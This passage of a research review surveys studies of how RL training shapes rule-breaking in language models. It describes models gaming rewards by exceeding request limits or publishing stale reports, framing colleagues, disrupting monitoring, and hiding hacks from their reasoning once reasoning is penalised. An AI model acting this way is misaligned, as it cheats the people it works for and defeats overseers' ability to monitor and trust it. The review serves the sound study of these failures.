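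These figures assume that success rates stay fixed. If the model instead learned from the first round to pass every time, whether or not it broke the rule, rule-breaking would level off at 11%, its share after that round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports using such calculations to predict the direction of a change rather than its speed. The study tracked features of a model's internal activations over 20 GRPO updates on school word problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature moved, but the size and course of the change varied between features.

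### Rules that limit the reward

Sometimes no amount of skill lets a model earn as much honestly as it could by cheating. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with exactly this property. Each task has a solution that meets the basic goal within the rules, but

$$\max_{\text{within the rules}} V \;<\; \max_{\text{outside the rules}} V$$

where V is the reward for the task. To check a task, Shen ran one solution of each kind through the same tools that the model would use, and confirmed that the rule-breaking one earned more than any obedient one could.

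In one kind of task, the model completes jobs using local computation and a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the limit, and the extra requests produce real work. In another, the model repairs something and publishes a report showing that the repair passed its checks, but it can also publish an old report that no longer applies. The instructions for every task state the rules.

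Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, once with the task reward alone and once with a penalty for breaking the rules. These are the results on the request tasks, from 48 attempts by each model under each allowance:

| Measure | Before RL | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Earned more by breaking a rule than obedience could earn | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
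| Finished the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, small allowance (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained on task reward alone became more capable, since it also did more work when the allowance was large enough, and this makes its rule-breaking harder to notice. The reward was more clearly unreliable on the repair tasks, where the reported score rose toward its maximum while the model did less actual repair. Violations also appeared on some tasks where Shen had seen none before training, although a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear in a few dozen attempts.

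Mixing in tasks that didn't reward rule-breaking slowed the change but didn't stop it. After equal amounts of training, the rate of profitable violations on the request tasks was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded them and 81.3% when all did. But after 128 updates, the model trained on the mixture had reached 97.9%. The other three quarters of its tasks may also have contributed, because they allowed and rewarded generous use of the outside service. The model could have learned to make many requests without learning to check whether it was allowed to.

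The habit carried over to new request tasks and to a version of the resource tasks set in a workshop. The evidence that it spreads further is weaker. A model trained on other reporting tasks replaced truthful test reports with handwritten ones, which broke a rule but did not increase its reward. Another model, trained only on the repair tasks, cheated in 68% of its attempts at 25 outside tasks, compared with 32% before training. Shen presents those 25 tasks as illustrations, so the figures don't estimate how often the habit spreads.

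A penalty of 1 point countered the habit. A program records every action, and the model receives the penalty if any action broke a rule. Following the rules becomes the best policy when the penalty exceeds the gap between the two maxima above. If the best solution that follows the rules scored 0.7 and the best one that breaks them scored 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 would be enough.

Shen found that obedience learned this way also transferred to release tasks unlike any in the models' training, in which the rules about evidence and approval change partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone, though both did all the work. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break rules was only partly effective.

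Such a penalty requires a reliable record of violations, which Shen's environments supply by design but real workplaces often lack. Shen also stated the rules in the instructions rather than teaching obedience with demonstration traces, so the experiments show how quickly reward can override an instruction. They don't test whether a habit of obedience learned in SFT would last much longer. The odds calculation suggests that such a habit would delay this effect, but that more of the same training would eventually overcome the habit.

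### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task might also become less trustworthy on others. In 2025 work at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and others found that models that learned reward hacking in the company's own RL coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. When the training prompt presented the hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but showed little of the wider misconduct.

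One way to understand this is that the same reward can reinforce different behavior depending on the prompt. If the prompt forbids a hack and the model uses it anyway, the rewarded response also disobeys the user. If the prompt permits the hack, the same code is compatible with doing as the user asks. The model may therefore learn something different in each case about how to treat instructions in general.

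Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, with less consistent results. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss on programming problems that a model could pass by cheating in any of three ways, such as ending the program with a success signal.

In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, so the models could know of them only from about 70,000 artificial documents they had trained on earlier. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did. After training on the documents, the models cheated very rarely without a hint, so the gpt-oss models may not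 have cheated often enough for RL to reinforce it.

Misconduct beyond cheating varied widely between tests. The most misaligned of the Olmo models trained on documents had an average misconduct rate of 12.8% over six tests, but most of this came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run with a different random seed did so 39% of the time. Both runs had rates below 8% on two of the other tests. The smaller Olmo model also showed a slight increase in misconduct in a comparison run where cheating was impossible, so cheating may not explain all of the increase.

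Golechha and colleagues also trained the smaller Olmo model with six framings. It learned to cheat under every one, soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt told it not to. But on the tests of falsely incriminating a colleague and disrupting a monitoring system, misconduct was highest after training with prompts that approved of cheating, the opposite of what we would expect from Anthropic's result. With one run per framing and little misconduct overall, this evidence is too weak to refute Anthropic's finding, but it does mean developers shouldn't assume the same remedy will work on other models.

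What a model learned before RL may affect how far misconduct spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with RL that rewarded insecure code and wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance. One version had been through safety training, and the other, a "helpful-only" version, had not. Both began to show malicious intent in response to unrelated questions, but the helpful-only version did so substantially more.

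When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers instead, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL because the model learns from its own responses. In SFT the wrong answers come from outside, so the model can learn from them without first producing any itself. The odds method can be used to illustrate how large the effect in RL could be. If one model initially responds maliciously 0.1% of the time and another 2%, and training multiplies the odds by 50 in both, the first would end at about 5% and the second at about 51%.

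This is encouraging for protecting a model with earlier training, but the comparison has weaknesses. The SFT and RL experiments used different models. For RL, the researchers also tested each model at the latest point before its responses became too incoherent, which could be at a different stage of training for each version, so the result doesn't show whether safety training slows the spread or limits it. The grader also rewarded bad advice directly, which is a stronger push than most reward hacking gives. When the researchers studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

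Dispositions can also change back quickly. One model became broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, and 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misconduct.

### Whether the model admits the shortcut

Some of the models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for wrong answers described a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. This openness is also a trait that RL can change, separately from the conduct it describes. If a model can break rules, developers would at least want its reasoning to show when it does.

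Whether traces keep disclosing rule-breaking depends on whether the reward takes the reasoning into account. In the example at the start of this section, suppose nine in ten of the rule-breaking traces mention the violation. A reward for passing the tests favours open and silent rule-breaking equally, so after four rounds 57% of traces break the rule, and nine in ten of those still mention it. Suppose instead that a trace loses its reward whenever it mentions the violation. Open rule-breaking disappears after one round. But silent rule-breaking, which started at 0.5% of traces, still passes the tests 90% of the time. It makes up more than half of all traces after seven rounds, so the penalty delays a rule-breaking majority by only three rounds, and none of the remaining violations are mentioned in the reasoning.

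Google observed something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. It was a small run, separate from any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

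- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure fairly measures how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open hacks fell only from 89 to 80. So the use of hacking vocabulary declined much faster than open hacking. The model may have started describing its hacks more briefly, or discussing hacking less in responses where it didn't hack.

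In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The persistence argument also predicts this stability for a trait that does not affect the reward. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to DeepSeek's safety reward for R1, which scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

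However, a reward that ignores the reasoning doesn't make a model candid if it wasn't already. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when SFT teaches candour before RL. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. RL then rewarded the model for choosing the cued answer, whatever its reasoning contained.

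Before RL, the researchers taught one copy of the model to admit when a cue influenced it. Claude edited the model's traces so that they acknowledged the cue, and the model trained on the edited versions. They taught a second copy to ignore cues, and left a third as it was. These are the averages for cues that the models had not seen in SFT:

| What SFT taught | Admits the cue's influence, before RL | Admits it, after RL | All responses that follow the cue silently, after RL |
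|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To admit their influence | 43% | 94% | 6% |

After RL, all three copies followed the cue at least 99% of the time. Learning to ignore cues had reduced this rate from 10% to 2.5% before RL, but RL erased the benefit. The reward directly discouraged resisting cues but not admitting their influence, which became more than twice as common.

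Admitting the influence of the professor's opinion could become more common without being rewarded itself, through its association with the rewarded answer, like "hmm" in the earlier example. A trace that calls the opinion decisive will nearly always end with the professor's answer, while ordinary reasoning usually leads to a different one. The untaught model seldom wrote traces that admitted the influence, and it may have learned to reach the cued answer without mentioning the opinion before such traces became common. Once every response earns the full reward, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common and could help test this explanation.

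The admissions also became less informative as they became more common. Before RL, they usually named both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, many were closer to a stock phrase about having noticed a hint. Late in training, the model claimed to be influenced almost every time. Since 90% of the training prompts contained a cue to follow, there was little penalty for false admissions. RL also included the two cues used in SFT, which may have helped the habit persist. Still, when Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of RL, the model taught to admit influence followed them without saying so in only 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the model that had not been taught to.

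Turpin's team deliberately rewarded wrong answers. Under ordinary RL, which rewards right ones, models tend to become more open about their use of hints at first, then stop improving. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic reported this pattern in 2025, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined it in more detail in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a small model distilled from R1, rewarding only accuracy and format. At intervals they added hints to test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced responses that the judge correctly identifies by the share of uninfluenced responses that it correctly identifies, so shares of 80% and 70% give a score of 0.56.

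| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. But the differences between subjects suggest that candour depends on what the model is trained on. Training on instruction following may help because it teaches the model to attend closely to the prompt, where the hints are. Candour didn't reliably increase with ability, and in some subjects the two moved in opposite directions.

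The gains also came with narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers didn't depend more on the reasoning. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that outcome rewards don't guarantee that a model's answer will depend on its reasoning. A model could become easier to monitor on these tests without relying more on the reasoning it writes.

The KL penalty, which is meant to preserve what SFT taught, may even make cheating harder to detect. In two comparisons, one for each size of Olmo, Golechha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning and actions diverged more with a penalty of 0.02 than with none. The models often worked toward an honest solution in their reasoning, then submitted a cheat. For the smaller model, cheating was about as common with the penalty as without it. The researchers haven't repeated the comparisons with other random seeds.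 A plausible explanation for the result is that the penalty applies to every token, but a cheat may need only a few, so a model can keep nearly all of its honest-sounding reasoning and still get the reward for cheating.
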